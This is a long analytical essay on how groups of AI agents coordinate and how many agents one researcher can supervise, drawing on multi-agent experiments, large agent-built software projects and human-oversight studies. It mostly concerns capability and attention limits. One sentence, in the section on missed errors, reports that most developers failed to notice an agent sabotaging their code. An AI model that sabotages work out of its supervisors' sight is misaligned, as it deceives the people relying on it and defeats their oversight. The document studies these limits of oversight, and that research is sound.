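Neither OpenAI's report nor *When AI builds itself* gives the time researchers spend in meetings or waiting for decisions, or the number of people on each project. The companies' accounts do suggest that choosing what to do has become harder relative to doing it. Anthropic reports an explosion of new ideas, tools and initiatives from employees who work with its models, far more than it can pursue. In the survey of 18 employees for the Mythos Preview system card, people reported that the model's weaknesses included understanding the organisation's priorities and managing ambiguous week-long tasks. An agent with those weaknesses can suggest more options without helping much to choose among them.

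Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how some of the company's teams have adapted. This product blog post promotes a tool for using Claude in group chats, so it is better evidence of what these teams do than of how well their practices work. People at Anthropic discuss and set each team's long-term goal, and teams reserve their meetings for the most important work. They put decisions, specifications and meeting notes where agents can search them, because agents have no access to conversations in a corridor. Agents that can read the notes do not suggest projects the team has already dropped.

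A searchable written record brings back the shared workbook of OS/360. Keeping up with the workbook's daily changes was a burden for people, but agents would read them quickly. People still have to write everything down, and the record does not help them agree.

Teams at Anthropic also had to prevent people from duplicating one another's work. Without clear roles, the company says, people run fleets of personal agents on the side, and several of these agents may track the same metrics. A shared agent can do this once for everyone. AI can worsen duplication within a team if starting a task takes less effort than asking whether a colleague has already done it.

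Some of the teams limit how much work their agents do in a day so that people can engage with the results and keep up with reviews. Giving up some individual speed makes sense if unreviewed work has little value or causes trouble later. The limit would also cap the team's speed in a way that surveys of individual productivity would not detect.

There is even less evidence about team size. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, because every employee will direct a pyramid of agents, but it presents no staffing data. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the number of researchers they employ, which would show whether AI was replacing staff. Companies would also have to record how many people worked on each project to find out whether coordination costs were pushing them towards smaller teams, since a laboratory could keep all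 its researchers and divide them into twice as many groups.

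## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Anthropic expects every employee to direct a pyramid of agents, which would have to combine their work. Trammell expects this to be easier for agents than for people, partly because new copies need no training. But each copy works from its own record of the task and learns what the others are doing only from their messages and files.

Researchers have begun to test whether groups of agents follow Brooks's pattern. Their experiments compare groups that differ in size from the start, and many record whether a group succeeded rather than how long it took. They do not test Brooks's law itself, because they do not add agents to a late project.

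### Teams of one to five agents

The most direct test of speed is *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Teams of one to five agents, all running the same model, did three programming jobs: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data and drawing an image in code. Each job had 20 subtasks and came in three versions, which differed in how many subtasks had to wait for others.

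They compared the teams' speed with Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* agents are faster than one by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In the highly parallel version, 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent. If each subtask takes one unit of time, the two serial subtasks take 2 units and five agents finish the other 18 in 3.6 units. The job takes 5.6 units instead of 20, a speedup of about 3.6.

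| Version of the job | Subtasks that can run in parallel | Amdahl's limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 18 of 20 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 4 of 20 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks to agents in advance. As the formula predicts, teams gained most on the highly parallel jobs, where they were typically about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. The speedup on the highly parallel jobs was significantly below Amdahl's limit, except for teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

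Teams could in theory exceed Amdahl's limit on these jobs, because the formula assumes that everyone else stops while one worker does the serial part. In the mixed version, one agent could work through the chain of ten dependent subtasks while another did the ten independent ones. If all subtasks took equally long, the pair would be twice as fast as one agent, but the formula gives two agents a speedup of only 1.33. Teams may therefore have lost more to coordination than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

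In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and messaged each other about who would do what. The median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned work, so more than half of the self-organising runs took longer than a single agent would have. This is the closest result in these experiments to Brooks's claim that extra workers make a job later.

According to the agents' records, two agents sometimes edited the same file at once, and one silently overwrote the other's work. Agents also replaced files that a teammate had finished earlier, or started a subtask before anyone had completed the one it depended on. Self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams whose work was assigned. They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked but finished nothing. Larger teams sent more messages than smaller ones.

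One advantage of letting the agents choose their own work was that they could take over a slow agent's unfinished subtasks. This reduced the median gap between the slowest agent and the rest from 2.6 seconds to 1.4. A second or two hardly matters, but the same flexibility could be valuable on tasks that take hours.

On the highly serial jobs, even teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organising teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

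The comparison probably overstates the advantage of assigned work. Mieczkowski and colleagues knew in advance which subtasks depended on which, and they did not count the time they spent dividing the work. A research group has to discover many of these dependencies as it works, so a person or an orchestrator would have to keep reassigning the work.

### Groups and single agents on equal budgets

A group might also solve problems that a single agent can't. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They gave groups and single agents the same overall budget, so each member of a group could do less than an agent working alone.

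The researchers compared four kinds of group. In independent groups, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without checking them. In decentralised groups, the agents debate one another. In centralised groups, an orchestrator divides the task and checks the results. Hybrid groups also have an orchestrator, but the other agents can send some messages directly to one another.

| Benchmark | Success of a single agent | Change with the best kind of group | Change with the worst |
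|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes, so the gain of 80.8% for centralised groups in financial analysis means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of group was −0.3%. The smaller differences for command-line tasks and software repair are unreliable because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

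The agents' records suggest why the results differed so much. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft benchmark, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed any real work. The group then used much of its budget on messages.

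Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, since there is less left to gain. The idea is plausible, but the 45% figure is poorly supported. It is the ratio of two coefficients in their statistical model, and the numerator is not significantly different from zero. The interaction behind the rule also became much less certain when the researchers accounted for the correlation between results from the same benchmark. On the office tasks, decentralised groups did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time, contrary to the rule.

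How agents communicated affected how much work they did and how errors spread.

| Structure | Success | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is a token-based estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent groups made 17 times as many mistakes. They failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of only 1.2. The order of the structures still makes sense, because with an orchestrator or a debate, an agent has a chance to catch an error before it reaches the final answer.

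The number of turns rose roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72. At that rate, doubling a group would multiply its turns by 3.3, which is close to the growth in Brooks's count of pairs, about fourfold when a large team doubles. However, the estimate uses averages for a few team structures, and groups of three took from 11 to 26 turns depending on how they communicated. The estimate therefore mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of making them communicate more.

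The full statistical model had a modest fit, explaining 37% of the variation in held-out results. A simpler version with only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. The full model was better at ranking structures and picked the best one for 87% of held-out combinations, but those combinations came from benchmarks already used to fit the model.

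### Pairs of coding agents

Many of these tasks did not need a group. In software, however, two people often have to change related code because they are building different features. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks of this kind. The two agents in a pair each had to add one feature to the same open-source program, and each could see only its own instructions. The agents worked on separate copies of the code but could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

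Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Some of this decline may have nothing to do with coordination. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, the group had more to get right. If agents succeed or fail independently, a success rate of 68.6% for two agents implies 83% for each agent, which gives 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, so larger groups probably did have more trouble working together, but on these assumptions that trouble explains a little under half of the decline.

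Paired agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits but did not make the pairs significantly more successful. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their functions should accept, and the combined program failed.

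The most useful messages came early. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of pairs had conflicting edits, compared with 52% otherwise. Easier tasks may explain part of this difference, although it appeared at nearly every level of difficulty. The researchers also read the records of 50 failures. In 42% of them, one agent announced what it was doing and the other did not take that work into account. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and the remaining 26% involved problems such as unanswered questions.

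The separate copies made all of this harder than it is in ordinary programming. An agent told that a function was finished could not look at the function. Human programmers can usually read a colleague's latest changes before building on them, and so can agents that share a repository. The test is good evidence that these models communicated poorly, but they would probably have failed less often with better access to each other's work.

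Agents can also have trouble sharing information when they aren't editing the same code. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents and asked for an answer that depended on all of it, such as the largest number or a sorted list. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of two agents was 15 to 49% lower than that of a single agent that had all the data. With 50 agents, it was 80 to 100% lower on the harder tasks.

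The agents often passed on the right information but failed to combine it. On the simplest tasks, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% with partial credit but only 62% when answers had to be fully correct. The test was demanding because the total data grew with the number of agents and every agent had to report the complete answer. In a company, one person would normally put the answer together and tell the others.

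### Agents that give the same answer

Copies of the same model may also add little because they all have the same idea. Trammell raised this possibility with his example of a hundred Einsteins, and Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to measure it. They calculated how many independent agents would provide as much information as a group whose answers are correlated. If *N* agents have a correlation of ρ between their answers, the effective number is

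*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

The effective number of agents equals the actual number if their answers are unrelated (ρ = 0), and is one if their answers are always the same (ρ = 1). For values of ρ in between, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join.

When copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, debated hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.85, so thirty agents were equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones. The limit was lower for a larger version of the same model, whose copies agreed more. Mixing three families of models reduced ρ to 0.54, which raised the limit to 1.9.

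Debate could make the overlap worse. On math problems with open-ended answers, 30 agents that only reconsidered their own work had an effective number of about 6, while 30 that debated had an effective number of 1.8. The greater diversity without debate did not help much, though. Both methods raised accuracy from about 10% to 26–28%, so the benefit seems to have come from agents rechecking their answers rather than from hearing what other agents thought.

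Agreement is fine when the answer is right. A group of strong models may count as one agent because every copy solves the problem, in which case a company should run one copy to save money. The calculation applies only to agents that all answer the same question, so thirty identical agents with thirty different tasks would not be redundant in this sense.

Identical agents may choose the same task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another trial, agents could build anything impressive they liked, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

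An orchestrator can prevent this kind of duplication by giving each agent a different task. Without one, a research group that asked 30 copies of a model to choose the most promising experiment might pay for the same experiment many times.

### The claim that eight agents are best

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) seem to give a more precise answer about group size in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They had groups of 1 to 32 agents develop eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The best size they found was eight agents for five of the applications, and between six and just over eight for the other three.

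The "best" size is the one at which the group used the fewest tokens per agent. Suppose one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build an application, eight agents use 400,000 to build the same one, and 16 use 960,000. The best size is then eight, at 50,000 tokens per agent, compared with 100,000 for one agent and 60,000 for 16.

| Agents | Tokens in total | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
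| 8 | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| 16 | 960,000 | 60,000 |

Eight agents have the lowest figure in the last column, but they used four times as many tokens to build the application as one agent did. A group could also lower its tokens per agent by including members that did nothing. In the experiment, total token use kept rising as groups grew, so one agent was the best size when judged by the tokens needed to finish an application.

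A larger group could still be worth the money if it finished sooner or built something better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens per agent measure neither speed nor quality, so the number eight does not establish how many agents a company should use.

The "optimum" of eight agents might not apply to other projects, even when measured by tokens per agent. Suppose a project with *n* agents needs a fixed number of tokens *F* for planning, some more for each agent, and *bn*² for communication between pairs. Tokens per agent are then lowest when *n* is the square root of *F*/*b*, so an otherwise identical project with four times as much planning would have an "optimum" of 16 agents.

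The researchers also designed a system based on Brooks's surgical team, in which specialised agents communicate mostly through a coordinator. It performed about as well as existing systems and used a similar number of tokens, but it was slower. The extra time is reasonable if the coordinator prevents serious mistakes.

### Two large software builds

Short tasks give agents little time to settle into a division of labour. Larger projects have more work that agents can do separately, but also more opportunities for agents to interfere with each other's work.

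The company behind the code editor Cursor first let its agents coordinate as equals through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so that two agents would not take the same one. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. This slowdown would correspond to a contention term between 0.3 and 0.5 in the universal scalability law.

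After the company removed the locks, the agents tended to make small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the hard parts. The company made much more progress after it divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and each worker completed one task at a time without talking to other workers. Hundreds of workers could then share one codebase with few conflicts. They wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code in close to a week.

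The company had also created an integrator role to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers. It removed the role because the integrator caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. The senior engineer in Chen and Stratton's interviews caused a similar delay by being the only person who could approve changes.

Lin does not compare the project with one that used fewer agents, so the work of hundreds of agents on one program does not show whether the project is an exception to Brooks's law. The result could be impressive even if most of the effort was lost, for example if 200 agents did only as much as 50 perfectly coordinated ones would have done. The number of lines is also a poor measure of progress, as the records of human programmers showed.

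A second project shows more clearly when extra agents stop helping. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but one step required an existing compiler.

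These agents had no orchestrator and hardly communicated. Each claimed a task by adding a small file with its name to the shared repository, and an agent that found a task taken chose another. An agent had to wait only if there was nothing else useful to do, which may be why the method did not cause the queues that Cursor's agents had.

At first, hundreds of tests failed for different reasons, so each agent could pick a different one to work on. But on the Linux kernel, all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

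Carlini solved this by changing the task so that the new compiler built only a small random selection of the kernel's files and a reliable existing compiler built the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve one of the selected files. Each agent could test a different selection and find a different bug. This is very close to what Trammell calls parallelization technology, because a better testing method let the same number of agents do more at once. But the idea came from a person, and the agents had not found it while they were stuck.

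The agents also needed time to learn about the project, as newcomers do in Brooks's argument. They began each of the nearly 2,000 sessions with no knowledge of it and spent significant time reading notes that earlier agents had left, though no experienced agent had to stop work to teach them. Agents also often rewrote functions that already existed, and Carlini had to assign one agent to find and merge the duplicates.

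### Eighty agents building a game

Unlike these two projects, a test by Anthropic varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The company repeated the test with five models and three sets of instructions. It made little difference whether the instructions let the agents form their own teams, specified the types of team, or had them take orders from an agent that acted as chief executive.

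Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that ended up in the main version of the game. It also measured code sharing, which is the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote. Each file is weighted by the share the agent wrote. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. A score near zero means the agent worked almost alone.

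| Models | Pull requests merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large groups | Some |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Hardly any |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | More than the other recent models |

The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, and fell steeply for the two oldest models. In a group of 80, agents running Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests, about one per agent per hour, but closed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. This is the test's clearest sign of Brooks's pattern, because a large group produced a lot of work that it could not combine.

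Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided this problem because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, and even its sharing was low in absolute terms.

The test resembles the experiment that Trammell proposed, in which larger and larger groups work on the same problem for a fixed period. The results show something about how agents combined their work. But they cannot show how useful output changed with group size, because all of the games were bad and a merged pull request might have made a game better or worse.

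An earlier trial in the same report had a better measure of output. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, using a forum to coordinate and review each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, but Anthropic had told them to search only the core of each project. Per token, the two methods found a comparable number of flaws in the core.

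Coordination therefore did not noticeably reduce efficiency in this case. This is to be expected when agents work independently, because an agent that misses a flaw does not stop another from finding one. Some of the coordinating agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which might help in a longer search.

### Better models, training and separate work

These results leave two explanations for the improvement in newer models: they may have become better at working together, or at arranging the work so that they don't have to.

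Keeping work separate is often sensible, but it works only when someone can divide the task cleanly. Parnas recommended it for human programmers, and hundreds of Cursor's worker agents could share a codebase partly because they did not try to coordinate with each other. However, the pairs of agents in CooperBench had to change overlapping code, and the agents that worked on the Linux kernel had no separate tasks until Carlini created some. A research group whose next experiment depends on what everyone has just learned may also have little work that agents can do separately.

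There is some evidence that newer models are better at combining what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, and the decisive facts were spread among them. Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the information reduced accuracy even for the best group.

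General ability does not guarantee this kind of improvement. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by other agents. The agents lost nothing by sharing it, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups running OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while groups running the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%.

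The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the best result, so it could do the tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. Some other models mainly had trouble asking for information or finishing tasks, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the results of such models. A small reward for sharing helped models that withheld information. The experiment shows that a more capable model can cooperate less well than a weaker one, but it covered eight models, all older than the best ones now available, so it is weak evidence that ability and cooperation are unrelated in general.

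Researchers disagree about how much agents' coordination can improve without new training. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the CooperBench researchers consider the problem solvable, but not through better prompts. They want developers to reward models for successful coordination during training. Lin, by contrast, found that prompt wording mattered more than the model or the software that ran the agents. The disagreement may come from differences in the tasks. A prompt can tell a worker agent to finish its own assignment and leave everything else to a planner, but such an instruction helps less when two agents must agree on the design of the same function.

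Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models to decide how many agents to start and how to divide a task, instead of following fixed roles. Such training could explain Sonnet 5's results, but so could better general ability. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train two copies of the same model, only one of them on shared work, and give both a project that agents cannot easily divide. The developer would need to measure finished work as well as merged code, since a group can merge all its code and still build a bad game.

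## One researcher directing many agents

A researcher can avoid much of the coordination between agents by giving each one a separate task and having it report only to the researcher. The researcher then does the coordinating. The number of agents one researcher can direct depends on how long each agent can work alone and how much attention it needs when it stops.

### A day with four agents

Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a language model got worse at arithmetic after a change to its training data. At 9:00, the researcher divides the work among four agents. One will repeat the arithmetic test, another will compare the old data with the new, a third will train small models with and without the new data, and a fourth will look for similar drops in past experiments. Explaining the goal, the relevant files and what counts as an answer takes ten minutes per agent, so the fourth agent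 starts at 9:40.

At 10:15, the agent comparing the data asks whether to treat nearly identical problems as duplicates. The researcher is reading another agent's results and does not notice the question until 10:40, so the agent loses 25 minutes. The repeated test then shows no drop, while the small models show a clear one. The researcher needs half an hour to discover that the two agents used different versions of the test. By the afternoon it is clear that the new data contain fewer worked solutions, so the researcher stops the search of past experiments and briefs two agents on a new experiment.

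| Step | Closest of Brooks's causes | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the question | Work that must happen in sequence | One person can change the division in minutes |
| Briefing each agent | Training newcomers | It takes minutes instead of weeks, but recurs with every task |
| Answering queries | Communication | Agents deal only with the researcher |
| Checking results | Communication | Agents can write faster than a person can read |
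| Reconciling conflicts | Communication | The researcher has to find the conflict as well as settle it |
| Updating the plan | Work that must happen in sequence | The researcher can decide at once, without a meeting |

A human colleague needs training once, but an agent starts each session with only what someone has written down for it. A researcher who gives 12 ten-minute briefings a day spends 40 hours on them in a month of 20 working days. Reusing instructions reduces this time. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who often run several agents at once, and nine had prepared reusable instructions or other material.

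Communication grows more slowly than Brooks's pair count, as it does in a team whose members talk only to their lead. With *k* agents, there are *k* links instead of *k*(*k* − 1)/2. But every link runs to the researcher, who can attend to only one agent at a time, so the other agents may have to wait.

The third cause, work that must happen in sequence, changes least. However many agents the researcher has, they cannot run the afternoon's experiment until the morning's comparison suggests it. Unlike a team, though, the researcher can decide what to do next without waiting for a weekly meeting.

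### The fan-out formula

Engineers studied a similar problem with robots in the early 2000s. They used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can keep productively occupied at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the time a robot can work usefully without attention and the effort it takes to get it going again. If that effort is measured in minutes,

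fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time = unattended time / attention time + 1.

For example, an agent that works alone for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of the researcher's attention has a 50-minute cycle. It takes a fifth of the researcher's time, so the researcher can direct five such agents. A sixth agent would spend part of each cycle waiting for the researcher.

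| Unattended time | Attention time | Fan-out | Runs finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 | 6 |
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes, plus 5 for switching | 3.7 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 9 | 2 |

The first and third rows show why fan-out does not measure output. If agents did the same work twice as fast, they would run for 20 minutes instead of 40, and fan-out would fall from five to three. Computing costs would fall, but a fully occupied researcher would still finish six runs an hour, because each run takes ten minutes of attention. A team faces the same ceiling when each unit of output needs a fixed amount of coordination.

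To get more done, the researcher needs each minute of attention to start more useful work, as the four-hour runs do. Only two of these runs finish each hour, but each hour of attention yields eight hours of agent work, compared with four in the first row. The gain depends on the extra hours being useful, since an agent that goes wrong after 20 minutes can waste the remaining three hours and 40 minutes.

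Attention time also tends to rise with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They thought understanding the situation was probably the largest obstacle to a high fan-out, however capable the robots became. An alert can direct the person to the right robot, but the person may then need longer to work out why it needs help.

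People also leave robots alone for less time than they could. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured how long a simulated robot could run before it got stuck, but this overestimated how long users left it alone. Users stepped in when they saw trouble ahead, and they set short goals because they did not trust the robot with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out.

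The same could happen with agents. If an agent can work alone for four hours but the researcher steps in after 90 minutes, and each intervention still takes half an hour, fan-out is four instead of nine. Stepping in early may be worthwhile if it prevents hours of useless work.

### When the tasks depend on each other

The formula treats the tasks as independent. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this assumption in their own model of how many robots one operator can manage. But in research, one agent's result often changes what another should do.

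Dependence between tasks lowers fan-out in two ways. First, an agent may have nothing useful to do until another finishes. If only three of a project's tasks can start today, the researcher can usefully direct three agents, even if the formula allows nine.

Dependence also takes up attention. Suppose that after each run the researcher spends two minutes considering what the result means for each of the other agents. With *k* agents, attention time rises from 10 minutes to 10 + 2(*k* − 1). The researcher is fully occupied when attending to the other *k* − 1 agents takes exactly as long as one agent's unattended time:

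(*k* − 1)(10 + 2(*k* − 1)) = 40.

The solution is *k* ≈ 3.6, down from 5. Each agent still has only one link, but the researcher now has to think about every pair of agents, so Brooks's pair count applies to the researcher's own work. If agents used the same files, settings and version of the test, the researcher would have fewer effects of one agent's work on another's to consider.

### How much agents need from people

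At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. OpenAI counts each person's daily peak and includes subagents, which are agents started by other agents. A researcher who starts one agent, which then briefly starts three more, would count as running four. The trend shows that work is becoming more parallel, but it doesn't show how many agents people supervise directly.

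OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the company's heaviest users, those at the 99th percentile, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Sixty hours is equivalent to 2.5 agents running day and night, or 7.5 running throughout an eight-hour working day.

OpenAI also found that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If five such tasks each had an even chance of needing one, the probability that all five would finish without help would be 1 in 32. A researcher who started them in the evening should therefore expect at least one to have stopped or gone in the wrong direction by morning.

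This figure cannot be used directly in the fan-out formula. The four to eight hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, and the agent may need much less time. An intervention could also be anything from a one-line answer to an hour of rethinking. The figures do not show whether the agents asked for help or the researchers chose to step in. Success rates generally rose between January and July, so tasks of a given size may be needing less help, but researchers also began to delegate longer tasks.

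Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows which decisions people make themselves and which they leave to an AI agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

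A typical session had about four exchanges. Claude took around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Claude therefore tended to work unattended for longer when it did more of the planning, but this may be because people hand over the plan more often when the task is straightforward.

Claude also wrote an average of 2,400 words per exchange. Reading all of it would take about ten minutes at 238 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed that Long and colleagues cite. Much of this output is probably routine, so most people would skim it, but someone trying to read everything from five agents would soon fall behind.

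The study excludes sessions that ran without a person present, which make up a substantial share of use. It also covers many occupations rather than AI researchers in particular. People who leave agents alone overnight may hand over more of the planning than these averages suggest.

### Attention and switching

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who rarely ran many agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most of the others ran between two and four. One developer had spread small, separate fixes across 20 cloud sessions, as the formula predicts for independent tasks that need little attention.

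Most of the developers had started running agents in parallel to avoid waiting for one to finish. But they often missed the agents' errors and requests for clarification. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Waiting for an agent also takes up part of a person's attention. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), participants described dividing their attention between the agent and whatever else they were doing, because the agent could finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. The fan-out formula counts all of an agent's unattended time as available for other agents, but a researcher who keeps checking on the agent loses some of that time.

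Better tools can reduce these costs. Long and colleagues tested a planning tool and dashboard that warned of tasks likely to conflict and showed which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six similar tasks without it.

| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 4.2 | 5.7 |
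| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The number of tasks completed per minute rose by 63%, but the small increase in developers' sense of control was not statistically significant. Nine developers saw no difference in how easily they could verify the agents' work, four preferred the tool and three preferred working without it. Two said checking each session by hand had helped them remember what the agents were doing.

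This is good evidence that much of the effort of switching and tracking is avoidable. It is weaker evidence about how many agents a researcher could direct. The developers did not have to review or merge code, so the experiment left out much of the checking, which a dashboard speeds up less than switching and tracking.

### Missed errors

People can increase their fan-out by checking less carefully, often without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with one agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

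Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not. If these were the attention times for agents that worked alone for 40 minutes, the fan-out would be 4.7 with careful checking and 7.9 with quick checking. A researcher who checked quickly would seem to be directing more agents successfully, at least until the unfixed defects caused problems. The comparison overstates the extra time needed for careful checking, because the 10.8 minutes include repairing the defect.

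Finding an obvious error made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group is very small, but if the pattern is real, long runs of good work by reliable agents make the next mistake easier for their supervisors to miss.

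Each participant in this experiment supervised one agent. Supervising several would probably make checking harder, although experienced researchers working on their own projects might check more carefully than laboratory volunteers. Long and colleagues cite another experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code.

There is less evidence about long tasks. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) delegated fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards. After a four-hour run, a researcher may have to reconstruct dozens of choices that nobody watched the agent make.

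### Twelve agents on one research project

In *Glite ARF*, Philippov, Katunin and colleagues (2026) give a rare account of one person directing many agents on actual research. They used their software on three projects, two of which had up to 12 agents working at once. One was an entry for a competition to predict how difficult English words are for learners. The agents worked through 273 tasks, including 146 experiments, and the entry came first in one track of the competition and second in the other.

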